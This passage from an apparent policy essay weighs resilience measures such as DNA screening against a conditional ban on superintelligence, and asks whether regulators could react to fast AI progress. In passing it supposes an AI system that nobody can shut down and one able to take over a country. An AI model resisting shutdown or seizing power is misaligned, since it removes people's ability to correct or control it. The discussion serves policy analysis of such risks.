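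Scher and colleagues answer that resilience is worthwhile but insufficient. For some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, attack may take far fewer resources than defence. Even where defenders eventually win, there may be a period when attackers can use AI to break into systems that nobody has yet secured. They also find it "overwhelmingly likely" that superintelligence would produce at least one new technology too dangerous to defend against. They offer little evidence for that confidence, though a single such technology would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

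Resilience and a conditional ban are compatible. Better DNA screening would lower the chance that a system helps someone kill a million people, so a developer could cite the screening in a safety case. It would do much less to reduce the risk from a system that nobody can shut down.

The main disagreement is about whether people would have time to correct a mistake. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right about the pace of AI progress, a regulator that lifted a ban too early would probably see harm building up and could act. If AI improves itself much faster than institutions can react, the regulator could not act in time. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is some evidence for faster progress, but the estimate covers well-specified tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with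 checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Taking over a country is a very open-ended task, so a regulator should watch progress on open-ended work especially closely.
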